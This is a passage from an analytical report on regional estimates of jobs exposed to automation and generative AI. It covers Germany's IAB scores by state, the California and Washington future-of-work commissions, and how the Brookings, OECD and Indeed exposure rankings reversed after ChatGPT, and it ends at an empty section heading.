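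Berlin's share nevertheless nearly tripled between 2013 and 2019, while Saarland's nearly doubled. Berlin planners who concluded from the first edition that automation was a problem for factory states would have missed most of that rise.

Only three states, again Baden-Württemberg, Saarland and Thuringia, were far above the average on the 2022 scores. But the ranking depends on the 70 percent threshold. Kropp and colleagues instead calculate the average share of replaceable tasks across all of a state's jobs, using 2022 scores and 2024 employment. Germany's average is 55.0 percent, and the states range from 49.5 percent in Berlin to 57.4 percent in Baden-Württemberg. Saarland is within two percentage points of the national average. By this measure, the gap between the highest and lowest states shrank from 9.7 points in 2013 to 7.9.

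Differences within a state can be larger than differences between states. In Thuringia, average automation potential ranges from 48.8 percent in the town of Weimar to 63.6 percent in the district of Sonneberg. Many people in Sonneberg's labour market work across the state border, around Coburg in Bavaria, so a retraining plan that stopped at the border would suit the area poorly. Kropp and colleagues therefore recommend looking at labour-market regions, which follow commuting patterns, before drawing policy conclusions.

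### What changed between editions

Each edition raised the scores of different occupations. Between 2013 and 2016 IAB's coders added collaborative robots, 3D printing and self-learning software to their assessments, and in Thuringia the automation potential of business service occupations, which include accounting and administration, rose by 20 points. Security occupations rose most in the next edition, by 21 points. The largest rise in the 2022 edition was in IT and scientific occupations, which had previously scored low.

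The pattern by qualification also changed between 2019 and 2022. The average automation potential of expert occupations, which usually require at least four years of university, rose by almost 10 percentage points to 36 percent. For skilled workers with vocational training it rose by 3.5 points to 62 percent, and for unskilled workers it stayed at about 57 percent after IAB adjusted for a change in its classification of occupations. *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* (Kuhn and Seibert 2025), an IAB report on Berlin and Brandenburg, also emphasises how many expert tasks AI has made replaceable. A city with many office jobs, such as Berlin, has reason to pay more attention to the rise in expert occupations than to its overall score.

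Some changes in estimated automation potential don't come from technology. In Thuringia, the estimate for dental technicians rose from 20 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2022, mostly because coders decided that machines could now do nearly all of their core tasks. The estimate for IT support and consulting specialists fell from 52 to 28 percent, largely because BERUFENET now lists five occupations under that heading instead of two. The estimate for cemetery workers fell from 60 to 44 percent when hedge trimming and clearing snow became core tasks. States that compare their own editions need to check for such revisions before reading a change as progress in automation. The revisions matter less at national level, where IAB found that the rise since 2019 came mainly from new technical possibilities and that the scores of about half of all occupations had not changed.

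### Generative AI in the latest edition

IAB's 2022 edition included generative AI in its usual automation estimates rather than scoring AI separately. Its coders had counted AI since at least 2016, for example in checking incoming goods and reviewing applications, and they applied the same test to generative AI, asking whether it could do the whole task automatically. They judged that it could now write programs, which raised the automation potential of software developers by about 30 percentage points. The potential rose from 20 to 40 percent for journalists and authors, from 14 to 43 percent for radio and television announcers, and from 50 to 88 percent for fashion designers. For voice actors who dub films, the coders judged that machines could do every core task.

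The national share of high-potential jobs nevertheless rose by only 4 points, after rises of 10 and 9 points in the previous two editions. The 70 percent threshold is probably one reason. Expert occupations started from an average of 26 percent, so even a 10-point rise left most of them well below it. IAB also counts only tasks that could be fully automated, which keeps scores down. A program that halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract, but still requires the lawyer to check it, would count as exposure under the 2023 scores from Eloundou's team but would not raise IAB's score.

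The edition also describes the technology of 2022, before GPT-4 existed. IAB wrote in 2024 that generative AI could not yet argue systematically or recognise how things are connected, which planners can no longer safely assume. Yet Kropp and colleagues were still using the 2022 scores in 2026, when they told Thuringia that its average potential had risen by only 2.3 points since 2019. On IAB's three-year schedule, the next edition should cover 2025, and its scores are most likely to differ for IT, media and office jobs.

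### Did high-potential jobs grow more slowly?

In its 2024 edition, IAB wrote that automation potential had so far been closely linked to later job growth across Germany, with employment growing less on average in occupations with higher potential. It based this on its own studies from 2018 and 2020, but didn't give the size of the effect and left open whether the link still held.

Kropp and colleagues describe the same national link as negative but weak, but in Thuringia they found that occupations with higher potential in 2013 grew slightly more up to 2024. The relationship was statistically significant but too small to matter, and it depended heavily on one occupation. Unskilled warehouse workers had a potential of 66 percent in 2013 and then gained 5,700 jobs, the most of any occupation in the state. Skilled warehouse workers gained almost 2,500. Two occupations with low potential lost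 around 2,000 jobs. The test uses the change in the number of jobs rather than the growth rate, so large occupations weigh heavily in it.

However, a second calculation shows that employment in Thuringia shifted slightly towards work that machines are less able to do. If occupations had kept their old shares of employment, the state's average automation potential in 2022 would have been 57.3 percent, rather than the actual 55.8 percent.

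Kropp and colleagues tested whether, across Germany's 50 labour-market regions, those with higher automation potential had seen more change in their mix of occupations. Their first measure adds up the percentage points of employment that moved between 14 broad occupational groups, and potential had no significant effect on it in any edition. Their second adds up how fast each group's share grew or shrank, which gives small groups more influence. Potential had a significant effect on this measure, but the effect equalled only about 2 percent of the range between regions. Neither test measures whether regions with many high-potential jobs gained fewer jobs overall, which a state treasury would most want to know.

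The researchers explain the weak results by pointing to obstacles to adoption, such as ethical concerns in nursing, and to the extra demand that lower prices can create. New services can also create jobs, as online shopping did in warehouses. Large plants open and close for unrelated reasons, and some employers cannot fill their vacancies. Adoption has also been slow, and Kropp and colleagues cite a German Economic Institute survey in which only a third of firms had introduced AI by 2024.

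They conclude that high potential is better read as a sign that existing jobs will change and workers will need training than that jobs will disappear. That is a fair reading for 2013 to 2024, but employment was growing then and generative AI was new, so the evidence from those years doesn't show what will happen once firms adopt much more capable systems.

IAB looks ahead with a separate long-term projection, which combines assumptions about investment, productivity and new business models. In it, AI eliminates nearly as many jobs as it creates over 15 years and raises economic growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. IAB expects labour demand to rise most among IT and information firms and fall most among business service firms. For a state planning for total employment, this projection is a better starting point than the 38 percent figure.

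### Who used the estimates

IAB designed the state figures for planners. Buch and colleagues argued in 2016 that no single approach would suit every state, because the workers affected differed. In Saarland, Thuringia and Baden-Württemberg, more than a quarter of unskilled workers were in occupations with high automation potential. In Berlin, Hamburg and Brandenburg, the share was highest among specialists, such as people with a master craftsman's certificate or a bachelor's degree. Buch and colleagues recommended that regions monitor their own employment structure to find out what training they needed.

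The estimates reached state and federal officials. The Landtag, or state parliament, of Rhineland-Palatinate holds a copy of the 2018 state comparison. In 2019 IAB researchers presented state and district results to a body of the Bundestag, the national parliament, and *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt* (Matthes, Dauth and colleagues, 2019) answered questions from the Bundestag's inquiry commission on vocational training. The Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit) reported that the share of jobs with high automation potential in Baden-Württemberg rose from 36.8 to 41.3 percent between 2019 and 2022, and used this to argue for more training. IAB (2023) also presented the measure to a regional project in Wetzlar, Hesse, warning that it was a snapshot of technical feasibility.

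There is no good evidence that the estimates changed a decision. Presenting them to a parliament or quoting them in favour of training does not show that a state moved money, or opened or closed a course, because of them. Much of the advice that came with them would also have been sensible without them. Kropp and colleagues recommend that Thuringia's schools teach pupils how to learn, that vocational training prepare people for varied work, and that women get particular attention in digital courses. Their advice depends on the local estimates mainly where they suggest that the regions around Suhl and Coburg, which have many factory jobs, may need more retraining than others.

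In *Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt*, the latest national edition, Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus (2024) observe that Germans now discuss substitution potential less as a threat of unemployment than as a way to cope with a shortage of skilled workers. They warn against expecting too much of it, because firms do not always use the full potential and because AI needs people to install, maintain and check it. Demand for AI could also worsen the shortage of IT specialists. A state that cut its IT training places because software developers' scores had risen by 30 points would risk adding to that shortage.

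## American state commissions on the future of work, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, several American states asked panels of employers, union leaders and academics how automation would change work and how the state should respond. California's Future of Work Commission, which ran from 2019 to 2021, set five goals for 2030 covering jobs, pay, benefits and skills. Unlike IAB's researchers, it did not estimate how many of the state's jobs could be automated.

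California's commission was created in response to automation but wrote mostly about low pay. When Governor Gavin Newsom launched it in May 2019, the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom says new California commission will address jobs threatened by automation* (2019) gave cashierless shops, ordering kiosks at McDonald's and virtual hotel concierges as examples of the changes under way. Twenty-two months later, the newspaper's *A 'new social compact'* (2021) listed poverty, low wages and a frayed safety net as the main findings.

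Staff of the California Future of Work Commission planned from the start to look beyond automation. Their brief for the first meeting (California Future of Work Commission, 2019) noted that experts disagreed about how many jobs automation would eliminate. Low pay was easier to measure, and more than a third of the state's workers earned less than $15 an hour. The brief also warned that training could do little for these workers if the jobs available were bad.

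Governor Newsom of California appointed 21 members to the commission. The co-chairs were Mary Kay Henry, president of the Service Employees International Union, and James Manyika, who chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm. Five other members came from unions or workers' organisations, and others ran companies, business associations or a university. The commission also included the state controller, two legislators, the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, and Peter Schwartz of the software company Salesforce, a futurist known for scenario planning. The Institute for the Future, a Californian non-profit, ran the process, and four charitable foundations supported it. *Executive Order N-17-19* (2019) required all state agencies to cooperate.

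### What the commission heard about automation

The commission held seven monthly meetings up to March 2020. Only one, in October 2019, was mainly about technology, according to the list in the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Past Meetings and Materials*. Members had by then talked more about gig work than about AI, according to Capital & Main's *California's Labor Secretary Envisions the Future of Work*.

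*Technological Change and its Impact on Work* (2019), the California Future of Work Commission's briefing for its October meeting, said that estimates of job displacement "vary widely" and quoted a review that had found about as many opinions as experts. Two of the economists who gave evidence at the meeting submitted figures.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, argued that automation usually removes tasks and rarely whole jobs. Of the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census, he said, automation had eliminated only one, the lift operator. This offers planners little reassurance, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing, as had happened to London's filing clerks by 2014. Varian also compared an aggressive scenario for the spread of robots, which would cut the share of Americans in work by 1.76 percent over a decade, with ageing, which would cut it by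 2.7 percent. On those figures, the country would run short of workers before it ran short of jobs, but they left out software that does office work.

Jed Kolko, chief economist of the job site Indeed, came closer to a regional estimate by counting "routine" jobs, those that follow explicit rules, such as factory, sales and clerical work. They made up about a third of jobs in the San Jose area, which includes much of Silicon Valley, and half or more in much of inland California. Sixty-two percent of Americans with only a high-school education held routine jobs, compared with 11 percent of those with graduate degrees. Kolko considered professional and technical jobs less vulnerable.

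The California Future of Work Commission's final report, *A New Social Compact for Work and Workers* (2021), contains none of these figures and no estimate of exposure or displacement for California or any of its regions. On automation, the commission cited a 2017 McKinsey study to support a general statement that technology would probably create more jobs than it destroyed, and added that women, young workers, workers of colour and people without degrees were more likely to lose their jobs. Its regional evidence covered pay, rents, unemployment and a McKinsey grouping of counties by economic health. The report is a little careless even with this evidence, attributing two-thirds of the state's output and jobs to five counties in the summary but to seven in the main text.

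The commission did use state-level figures for the pandemic, reporting that Covid had made 6.4 million California jobs vulnerable to layoffs or cuts in hours or pay, and that only 22 percent of workers could consistently work remotely. Both figures came from McKinsey research, and the head of McKinsey's institute co-chaired the commission, so it could probably have obtained a state-level figure for automation too.

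An exposure estimate made in 2019 would probably have turned out wrong. Based on Kolko's evidence, it would have rated San Jose as safe, and retraining money would have gone inland. The commission avoided that mistake by not including an estimate, but it also had no way to check whether its goals would still make sense if automation sped up. It could have used scenarios to test this without a forecast. The final report has none, although Schwartz had written a well-known book on how to use them.

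### Five goals for 2030

The commission called its five goals "moonshots" and wanted them to be measurable, but it gave no baseline for the state on two of them.

| Area | Goal for 2030 | Starting point in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Enough jobs, guaranteed, for everyone who wants to work | 8.2 percent unemployment in November 2020 |
| Working poverty | None in the most vulnerable sectors, particularly hospitality, retail and care | Nearly 45 percent of about 7 million poor Californians live with a full-time worker |
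| Benefits | Double the share of workers with access to benefits | No overall figure |
| Job quality | At least 1.5 new high-quality jobs for each new low-quality one | Fewer than half of workers in a good job |
| Future jobs | Two to three times the share of workers in "future jobs", and two to three times as many people trained for them | None, because the state had yet to define a future job |

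The commission's goal of doubling the share of workers with benefits was possible only for benefits that half of workers or fewer already had. To end working poverty, the commission proposed raising pay to at least 75 percent of a local living wage for half the workers in hospitality, retail and care. That could leave the other half as poor as before.

In its *Update on Progress* (2020), the commission had drafted a much stronger job-quality goal of having 80 percent of workers in quality jobs by 2030. A Gallup survey the commission cited found that about 41 percent of Californian workers had good jobs. If the state started with 100 jobs, 41 of them good, and added ten at the final report's ratio of 1.5 good jobs to every other job, the share of good jobs would rise to just under 43 percent. Adding jobs at that ratio could never raise the share above 60 percent unless existing jobs also improved.

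The commission also made more concrete proposals to accompany its goals: at least a million jobs in clean energy, twice as many undergraduates prepared to start businesses, a trial of benefits that move with workers between employers, and a lab where workers and technology firms would design workplace tools together. It also called on the federal government to enact a job guarantee. Private firms would create most of the jobs, with the state and ultimately the federal government as a backstop.

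Only a few of the commission's proposals specified who would carry them out. The clearest was a monthly index of job quality, which the commission assigned to the state's labour agency and its business development office, with a forum twice a year to act on the results. In most of the others, the commission called on employers, investors or "stakeholders" to act, without estimating the cost. Its drafting rules told members to exclude nothing on grounds of political feasibility, an approach better suited to early discussion than to a report for a governor who has to balance a budget.

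### The pandemic and ChatGPT

California's commission was about to report in spring 2020 when Covid reached the state. Unemployment jumped from 3.9 percent in February to 16.4 percent in April. Members extended their work by nearly a year and added four findings, on essential workers, workers exposed to sudden shocks, job creation and the enforcement of labour law.

Their concern with job quality has held up, partly because it didn't depend on any forecast. In 2019, 40 percent of workers in the Fresno area earned less than $15 an hour, compared with 16 percent in the San Jose area. Low-paid jobs were also hard to keep filled. The state projected 1.12 million openings for personal care aides from 2018 to 2028 but growth of only about 185,000 jobs, so five in six openings would come from people leaving. Pay and access to training still matter under generative AI, because workers with few savings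 and narrow skills find it hardest to move to other work if they lose their jobs. The commission's warnings about employers who monitor staff or hire by algorithm were sensible, though they concern how employers use software on workers, not whether it replaces them.

The commission's main oversight was professional and technical work. Its list of California's fastest-growing occupations included application software developers, up 29 percent by 2028, and information security analysts, up 33 percent. The report does not consider whether technology might reduce demand for them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 20 months after the report came out, and in the exposure scores of 2023, almost every task in computer and mathematical jobs counted as exposed. The projections could still turn out right, but colleges could no longer safely rely on them to decide which courses to expand.

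Overlooking clerical work was a smaller mistake, since Kolko had listed it among the routine jobs at risk. The commission's biggest mistake was how it divided secure workers from insecure ones. It concluded that remote work had become normal for professionals, while "profound economic insecurity became the norm for nearly everyone else." That was a fair description of 2020, but like London's 2014 forecast, it treated office work that people can do remotely as safe.

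### Washington State's task force

Washington took a narrower approach. Its legislature created a Future of Work Task Force in 2018 (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report SSB 6544*, 2018), and the state's Workforce Board, a permanent partnership of labour, business and government, provided its managers. Like California, the task force worried about regional gaps. In the Washington Workforce Board's *Future of Work policy briefs* (2019), staff told members that unemployment was generally low but that many communities, mostly rural, had not recovered from the last recession.

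The task force shared California's assumption about technology jobs. In April 2019, its managers presented *The Future of Work Task Force* (Wilcox and McMurran, 2019) at an economic symposium, listing computer, mathematical and management occupations among those that were increasing.

Washington's recommendations were easier to act on than California's. The task force reported in December 2019, and GeekWire's *Task force urges Washington state leaders prepare tech driven workforce changes* lists 17 proposals in five areas, including $25 million for worker training and a study of how state government itself could use AI. The Washington Workforce Board's *Future of Work Task Force Policy Recommendations* begins with the board's own request for more money to train people already in work. It then recommends extending an existing training programme at the state's community colleges and requiring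 every employer that receives such money to have a body of workers and managers to oversee it. Legislators could approve or reject each of these in a normal budget session, whereas California's goal of doubling access to benefits gave its legislators nothing to vote on.

Washington's task force was also temporary, and the law behind it (Washington State Legislature's *Future of Work Task Force*) expired on June 30, 2020, as legislators had planned. The task force wrote all its advice before the pandemic and ended well before generative AI arrived. But the Workforce Board, which predates the task force, still publishes the task force's recommendations, so a later official would at least know which office to ask.

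### What California had left by 2026

A 2020 bill in the California Legislature would have made the California Future of Work Commission permanent by writing it into state law, with members serving four-year terms. Instead, the commission ended when it delivered its report. Participants at its first meeting had also suggested a state office of technology assessment, according to the commission's *Convening 1* (2019). Such an office could have revised the commission's view of software jobs after 2022, but the final recommendations did not include it.

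The report is hard to link to any law or budget line. The law firm AALRR's *The Future of Work (And Workforce Enforcement)* connected it with a proposal in the governor's budget to bring scattered workforce programmes together, but the commission had not recommended that merger, so the report deserves little of the credit. California may have pursued some of the goals under other names. But in July 2026 the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Future of Work Commission* page still had the report, the list of members and a form for subscribing to updates, with no account of progress towards any of the five goals. When the state turned to AI that year, with an executive order and an unemployment tracker, it had no commission to give the work to and no published index of progress to build on.

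Marina Gorbis, executive director of the Institute for the Future, praised the commission in the institute's *A New Social Impact* as an example of leaders taking a longer view than politics usually allows. The institute had designed and run the meetings, so her praise is not independent evidence, but it has some basis, since union leaders and technology executives spent 18 months on the same questions and agreed on a common text. When the report appeared, Capital & Main expected working conditions in the lowest-paid jobs to be "front and center" for the state's politicians in the years ahead. The Aspen Institute's *California's Plans for the Future of Work* (2021) is the transcript of a public discussion, held the week the report appeared, that brought the findings to a national audience.

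Recommendations can also go unadopted for decades. California set up a commission on automation in 1964, and a federal one followed with a 1966 report that recommended a guaranteed minimum income, a federal job guarantee and free community college. Staff recounted this history in the 2019 brief and remarked that "we have been here before." In 2021 the new commission also recommended a federal job guarantee, and proposed a working group to study new benefits such as a guaranteed income.

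The less generous reading, that nobody was responsible for carrying out the commission's report and there was no money to do it, fits the evidence better. The best example is a proposal the state could have carried out cheaply, which was to draw up criteria for "future jobs" and reconsider them every two years. Science, technology and engineering occupations were among the likely candidates. If California had set the first criteria in 2021, officials would have reviewed them in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and would have had to consider whether software development still belonged on the list.

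## How generative AI changed the estimates of which places are exposed

In January 2019 Brookings rated factory towns among the American places most at risk from automation, and San Jose, the largest city in Silicon Valley, among the safest large metropolitan areas. When it estimated exposure to generative AI in February 2025, the order nearly reversed. San Jose ranked near the top, and Toledo, an industrial city in Ohio that had been the most at-risk large area in 2019, ranked near the bottom. California's commission had shared the older view in 2021, when it treated remote office work as secure.

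Most of these places had much the same mix of jobs in 2025 as in 2019. The estimates changed because researchers were now scoring a technology that could do different tasks.

### Two maps in 2019

*Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019) covered about 800 occupations and the years 2016 to 2030. It used McKinsey data on the share of each occupation's tasks that existing technology could do, then averaged those shares for each area, weighted by its mix of jobs. Office administration, factory work, transport and food preparation scored highest. On average, 24 percent of tasks were automatable in occupations that require a bachelor's degree, compared with 55 percent in the rest, so areas with few graduates tended to score high.

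In metropolitan areas with fewer than 250,000 people, the average worker had a job in which machines could do 48 percent of the tasks. The figure was 55 percent in small industrial areas such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina. Among the 100 largest areas, it ranged from 50 percent in Toledo to 39 percent in Washington, DC. San Jose was at 40 percent, and New York, Boston and Durham were below 43 percent. Small university towns such as Charlottesville, Virginia, and Ithaca, New York, appeared "relatively well-insulated".

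Muro and colleagues warned that this could change as AI put pressure on better-paid work. Ten months later, the same three researchers published a second estimate, for AI alone, in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019). It used Michael Webb's patent-based scores. Webb's method drew on 16,400 AI patents and found at least one match in 740 of the 769 occupations it covered.

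The scores are in standard deviations from the average occupation, which scores zero. Market research analysts scored 3.03, sales managers 2.77 and computer programmers 1.96, while restaurant cooks scored −1.37. About 18 percent of American jobs, or 25 million, counted as highly exposed. Exposure rose with pay and peaked around the 90th percentile of wages, whereas in the January study the lowest-paid work was the most automatable.

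Brookings turned these scores into an interactive map in May 2020. San Jose, Seattle, Salt Lake City and the corridor from Boston to Washington were highly exposed. So were Detroit, Louisville and the farming and logistics centre of Bakersfield, California, because many AI patents concerned machines and production. Nevada moved from the most exposed group of states to one of the least exposed, because AI patents covered little of the work in its hotels and restaurants. Indiana and Kentucky, the two states with the highest scores in January, remained in the high-exposure area on the patent map.

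The patent scores also missed some of the jobs that generative AI would affect most. Web developers scored slightly below average, at −0.07, and human resources specialists scored −0.21. The most common verbs in the patents included "recognize", "predict" and "detect", which describe the AI of the 2010s better than systems that write text and code.

### The 2025 reversal

Brookings estimated exposure to generative AI using the 2023 scores from Eloundou's team. The most exposed large areas were office economies such as San Jose (43 percent), San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington. Las Vegas (31 percent), Toledo and Fort Wayne, Indiana, were among the least exposed. Within California, exposure ranged from 42.8 percent in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, to 26.7 percent in rural Mono County.

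The differences between counties are smaller than the change in ranking suggests. Exposure averaged 35 percent in the country's 821 highly urban counties and 30 percent in its 1,053 rural ones. A county near the bottom of the ranking could still have more than a quarter of its work exposed.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Brookings describes 43 percent as the share of San Jose's workers who could see half or more of their tasks change. But in its method note, it describes an average of occupation scores weighted by local jobs, which would be closer to the share of the area's tasks that AI could affect. Places would probably rank similarly either way, but a city should not read the percentage as the share of its workers affected.

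A made-up example shows how the ranking can reverse while everyone stays in the same job. An office city has 50 percent of its workers in offices, 20 percent in factories and 30 percent in care. In a factory town, the office and factory shares are swapped. Suppose the machines of the 2010s could do 35 percent of office tasks, 70 percent of factory tasks and 30 percent of care tasks. Exposure is then 40.5 percent in the office city and 51 percent in the factory town. If language models can speed up 60 percent of office tasks, 15 percent of factory tasks and 20 percent of care tasks, exposure is 39 percent in the office city and 25.5 percent in the factory town.

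The office city's score barely moved, which shows why a planner should not add the two maps together or treat the newer one as a correction. They cover different technologies, and robots have kept improving since ChatGPT appeared. Germany's IAB counts robots, software and AI in a single score, and factory states still rank highest on it. Toledo's low score in 2025 therefore means low exposure to generative AI, but its factories may still automate.

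The 2025 map relied on judgements about what GPT-4 could do. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) redid the map with Anthropic's measure of how people actually use Claude. The most exposed counties again included New York County, San Francisco, Santa Clara and King County (Seattle), and also included Boulder County, Colorado, and Hennepin County (Minneapolis). In the 100 most exposed counties, 14 to 19 percent of workers were in occupations where people already used AI mostly to automate tasks.

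State figures ranged from 10 to 17 percent. Nevada ranked last, while Arizona and Georgia were in the top 15. Anthropic's measure uses the 2023 scores as a filter, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Accounting for actual use could still have shifted estimated exposure towards smaller places, but it mostly did not.

### The OECD's regional estimates

In a 2024 chapter on regional labour markets in 36 countries, the OECD compared each region's risk from older automation with its exposure to generative AI and found the same reversal.

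For older automation, an occupation counted as high-risk if technology available at the end of 2021 could readily perform more than a quarter of the skills and abilities it requires. On average, 12 percent of workers were in such occupations. Greater London had the lowest share of any region, under 1 percent, and La Guajira in northern Colombia had the highest, at almost 29 percent. The OECD's earlier study of London used a different test and put the city's share at 8 percent. In 22 of the 28 countries with figures for several regions, the capital region had the lowest risk.

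For generative AI, the OECD adapted the 2023 rule, which is based on whether the technology can halve the time a task takes. A worker counts as exposed if at least 20 percent of their occupation's tasks meet that test, and as highly exposed if at least 50 percent do. When it announced the report, the OECD said that 32 percent of urban workers were already exposed, compared with 21 percent of rural workers. The share was 45 percent in Stockholm and Prague and 13 percent in Cauca, a mainly rural region of Colombia.

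Those shares are for chatbots like ChatGPT 3.5 without additional software. With such software, the share of highly exposed workers ranged from 16 percent in Guerrero, Mexico, to 77 percent in Greater London. Companies have since built much of this software, so the estimate that includes it is a better guide in 2026, though it still depends on definitions. Dwan-O'Reilly's study for London's city government used a different measure and put the city's share at 46 percent.

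Regions with a higher share of jobs at risk from older automation tended to have a lower share highly exposed to generative AI, a statistically significant relationship. The OECD concluded that regions once thought to be at comparatively low risk were now among the most exposed. Bogotá's share of highly exposed workers was more than three times La Guajira's. But some regions, including Andalusia, Sicily and Central Greece, scored low on both measures.

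The OECD attributes most of the regional differences to the mix of industries. In Europe, about a third of manufacturing jobs were at high risk from older automation, a far higher share than in any other industry. With additional software, almost 97 percent of workers in finance and insurance could be highly exposed to generative AI, compared with 7 percent in agriculture. Because the estimates rely on American task descriptions, they are less reliable for poorer rural regions than for Stockholm or London.

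### Where the American rankings agree

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, measures exposure from job adverts instead of counts of existing jobs. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change the way people use them, then calculated the percentage of each sector's skills that AI could largely take over or share with a person. To estimate each area's exposure, it weighted the sectors by their share of the area's adverts in the year to May 2026.

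The most exposed of 386 metropolitan areas were San Jose (59), Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The least exposed, with scores of about 40, were Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania, where many adverts were for jobs in factories, shops and health care. The table compares four places across the estimates.

| Place | Older automation, January 2019 | AI patents, 2019 | Generative AI, 2025 | Adverts or Claude use, 2026 |
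|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose | 40% of tasks, second-lowest large area | High | 43%, among the highest | 59, highest of 386 areas (adverts) |
| Washington, DC | 39%, lowest large area | High | Among the highest | 54, third (adverts) |
| Indiana | 48.7%, highest state | High | Fort Wayne among the lowest | Not listed |
| Nevada | Among the highest states | Among the lowest states | Las Vegas 31%, among the lowest | Lowest state (Claude use) |

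Every estimate since 2019 that measures exposure to AI alone ranks San Jose and Washington high, and none ranks Nevada high. These rankings are reliable enough to plan around. The exposure of manufacturing areas is less certain, because patent-based estimates showed Detroit and Louisville as exposed, while language-model scores are low for factory work.

The choice of measure also changes how some smaller places rank. Lexington Park, Maryland, and Huntsville, Alabama, were both in Indeed's top ten, although neither is known as a technology centre. Employers in both advertise many technical jobs because Lexington Park has a naval air station that tests new military technology and Huntsville is a centre of aerospace research. The change was even greater for smaller university cities. Brookings singled them out as well insulated in 2019, but PropertyCasualty360's *US cities most vulnerable to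 AI-driven job loss* (2026) reports that they were among the most vulnerable places in an index of jobs at risk from AI that Tufts University researchers published in 2026.

Most of Indeed's ranking is a poor guide to individual places. Huntsville, in tenth place, scored about 49, and the 376 areas below it scored between roughly 40 and 49. If one hospital advertised many jobs that year, its area could move dozens of places. Indeed also gives each sector a single national score, which hides local differences within the sector.

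Advert data have another weakness for a city tracking its exposure over time. If local software firms stop hiring because AI does more of the work, software adverts become a smaller share of the total and the city's exposure score falls, so the city appears safer just as the disruption begins. Counts of people in work change more slowly and would be a better basis for a plan, with adverts as a supplement.

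### Did exposed places gain or lose jobs?

A ranking of exposed places is more useful if those places later do better or worse than others. Researchers have tested this mainly with a method called a shift-share design. It estimates a region's exposure as

E = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …,

where s is an industry's share of the region's jobs in a starting year and g is the national or global growth of the technology in that industry. For example, suppose a technology grows five times as fast in finance as elsewhere, so that g is 5 for finance and 1 for everything else. A region with 20 percent of its jobs in finance has an exposure of 1.8, and one with 5 percent has 1.2. Researchers use growth from outside the region because local adoption may have local causes. A city with a labour shortage might adopt AI and see employment change for the same reason. The method can still mislead if the industries that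 adopted AI fastest were growing or shrinking for other reasons.

Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) applied a shift-share design to American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 2000 to 2020. They measured AI's growth by the number of jobs in AI-related professions and found that exposure reduced employment. According to *AI adoption and jobs*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the study, AI lowered the employment rate in the average zone by 0.6 percentage points compared with a place that had not adopted it. The effect was most negative for low-skilled and production workers, and positive for the best-paid and for people in science and technology jobs.

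In Europe, by contrast, regions whose occupations were more exposed to AI had better employment growth, on average, from 2011 to 2018. Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger report this in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, after controlling for a range of other influences. In a companion article, *Diverging paths* (2024), they sort EU regions into four groups: high-tech service centres and capitals, the advanced manufacturing core, the southern periphery and the eastern periphery. They expect regions with strong research and innovation to gain jobs and peripheral regions to fall further behind.

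The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* includes a larger test of digital technology in general. Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues used linked worker-employer records and measured exposure from global patents in 40 digital technologies between 2012 and 2021, weighted by each region's industries in 2010. Across 12 European countries, and in the United States, employment as a share of the working-age population rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points between 2012 and 2017 in regions one standard deviation more exposed than average. That is 2,000 jobs in a region with 500,000 people of working age. In Canada the extra gain was 2 points.

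Barreto and colleagues used patents filed up to 2021 to explain employment up to 2017, so part of their exposure measure dates from after the outcome. They also say their results do not capture recent AI. For exposure to generative AI, they reprint the OECD's 2024 map, so the newest official regional estimates still cover only ChatGPT 3.5 and the software that might be built around it.

The European and American studies disagree about total employment but agree more about who loses. In the OECD's data, regions exposed to technologies suited to routine manual work lost such jobs, except in Germany. The loss came entirely from people leaving work altogether, and few moved to jobs in other regions. The new jobs went mostly to people who had not been employed before, many of them straight from education. The OECD (2026) concludes in the summary of the same *Outlook* that regional employment often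 recovers from such shocks but many displaced workers do not. A city that judges its plan by total employment could therefore overlook the displaced workers the plan was meant to help.

All of these studies end before ChatGPT's release, so they tested different kinds of technology from the generative AI covered by the new maps. The limited evidence from later years is mixed. In the OECD's 2024 chapter, about 82 percent of American online job adverts were for occupations exposed to generative AI in both 2021 and 2023, so employers' overall demand had not yet shifted.

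A newer study by Johnston and Makridis, described in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, is more positive. It compared each industry with the same industry in other states, where its exposure to AI can differ. Oil firms in Texas, for example, employ more coders and marketers than oil firms in Oklahoma. Where an industry's exposure was one standard deviation higher, output was about 7 percent higher and employment about 4 percent higher, which implies that output per worker was about 3 percent higher. But AI may not explain all of this difference, because states with more coders in their oil industry may also have faster-growing oil companies. An industry's total employment can also rise while it hires fewer beginners.

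Indeed found that employers were advertising somewhat fewer jobs in highly exposed areas. That might be an early effect of AI, but *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations rose in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and did not keep getting worse afterwards. If San Jose's unemployment rose in 2022 and 2023, the cause could have been a slump in technology firms unrelated to language models.

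National slowdowns can also look like local AI effects. In *Unemployment Woes Spreading Across Urban and Rural America*, Chinni (2026) compared county unemployment in January 2025 and January 2026 for the American Communities Project, which sorts counties into 15 types, but did not use any measure of AI. Unemployment rose in 12 of the types, including those with many well-educated workers. This fits the new estimates of exposure, but the increase was so widespread that it would fit most other estimates too.

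Nobody has yet shown that a place's score on the new maps predicts its unemployment. A convincing test would compare places with similar industries and similar trends before 2022, and follow young workers separately. California's data on who applies for unemployment benefits are one possible source.

### Planning when the ranking can reverse

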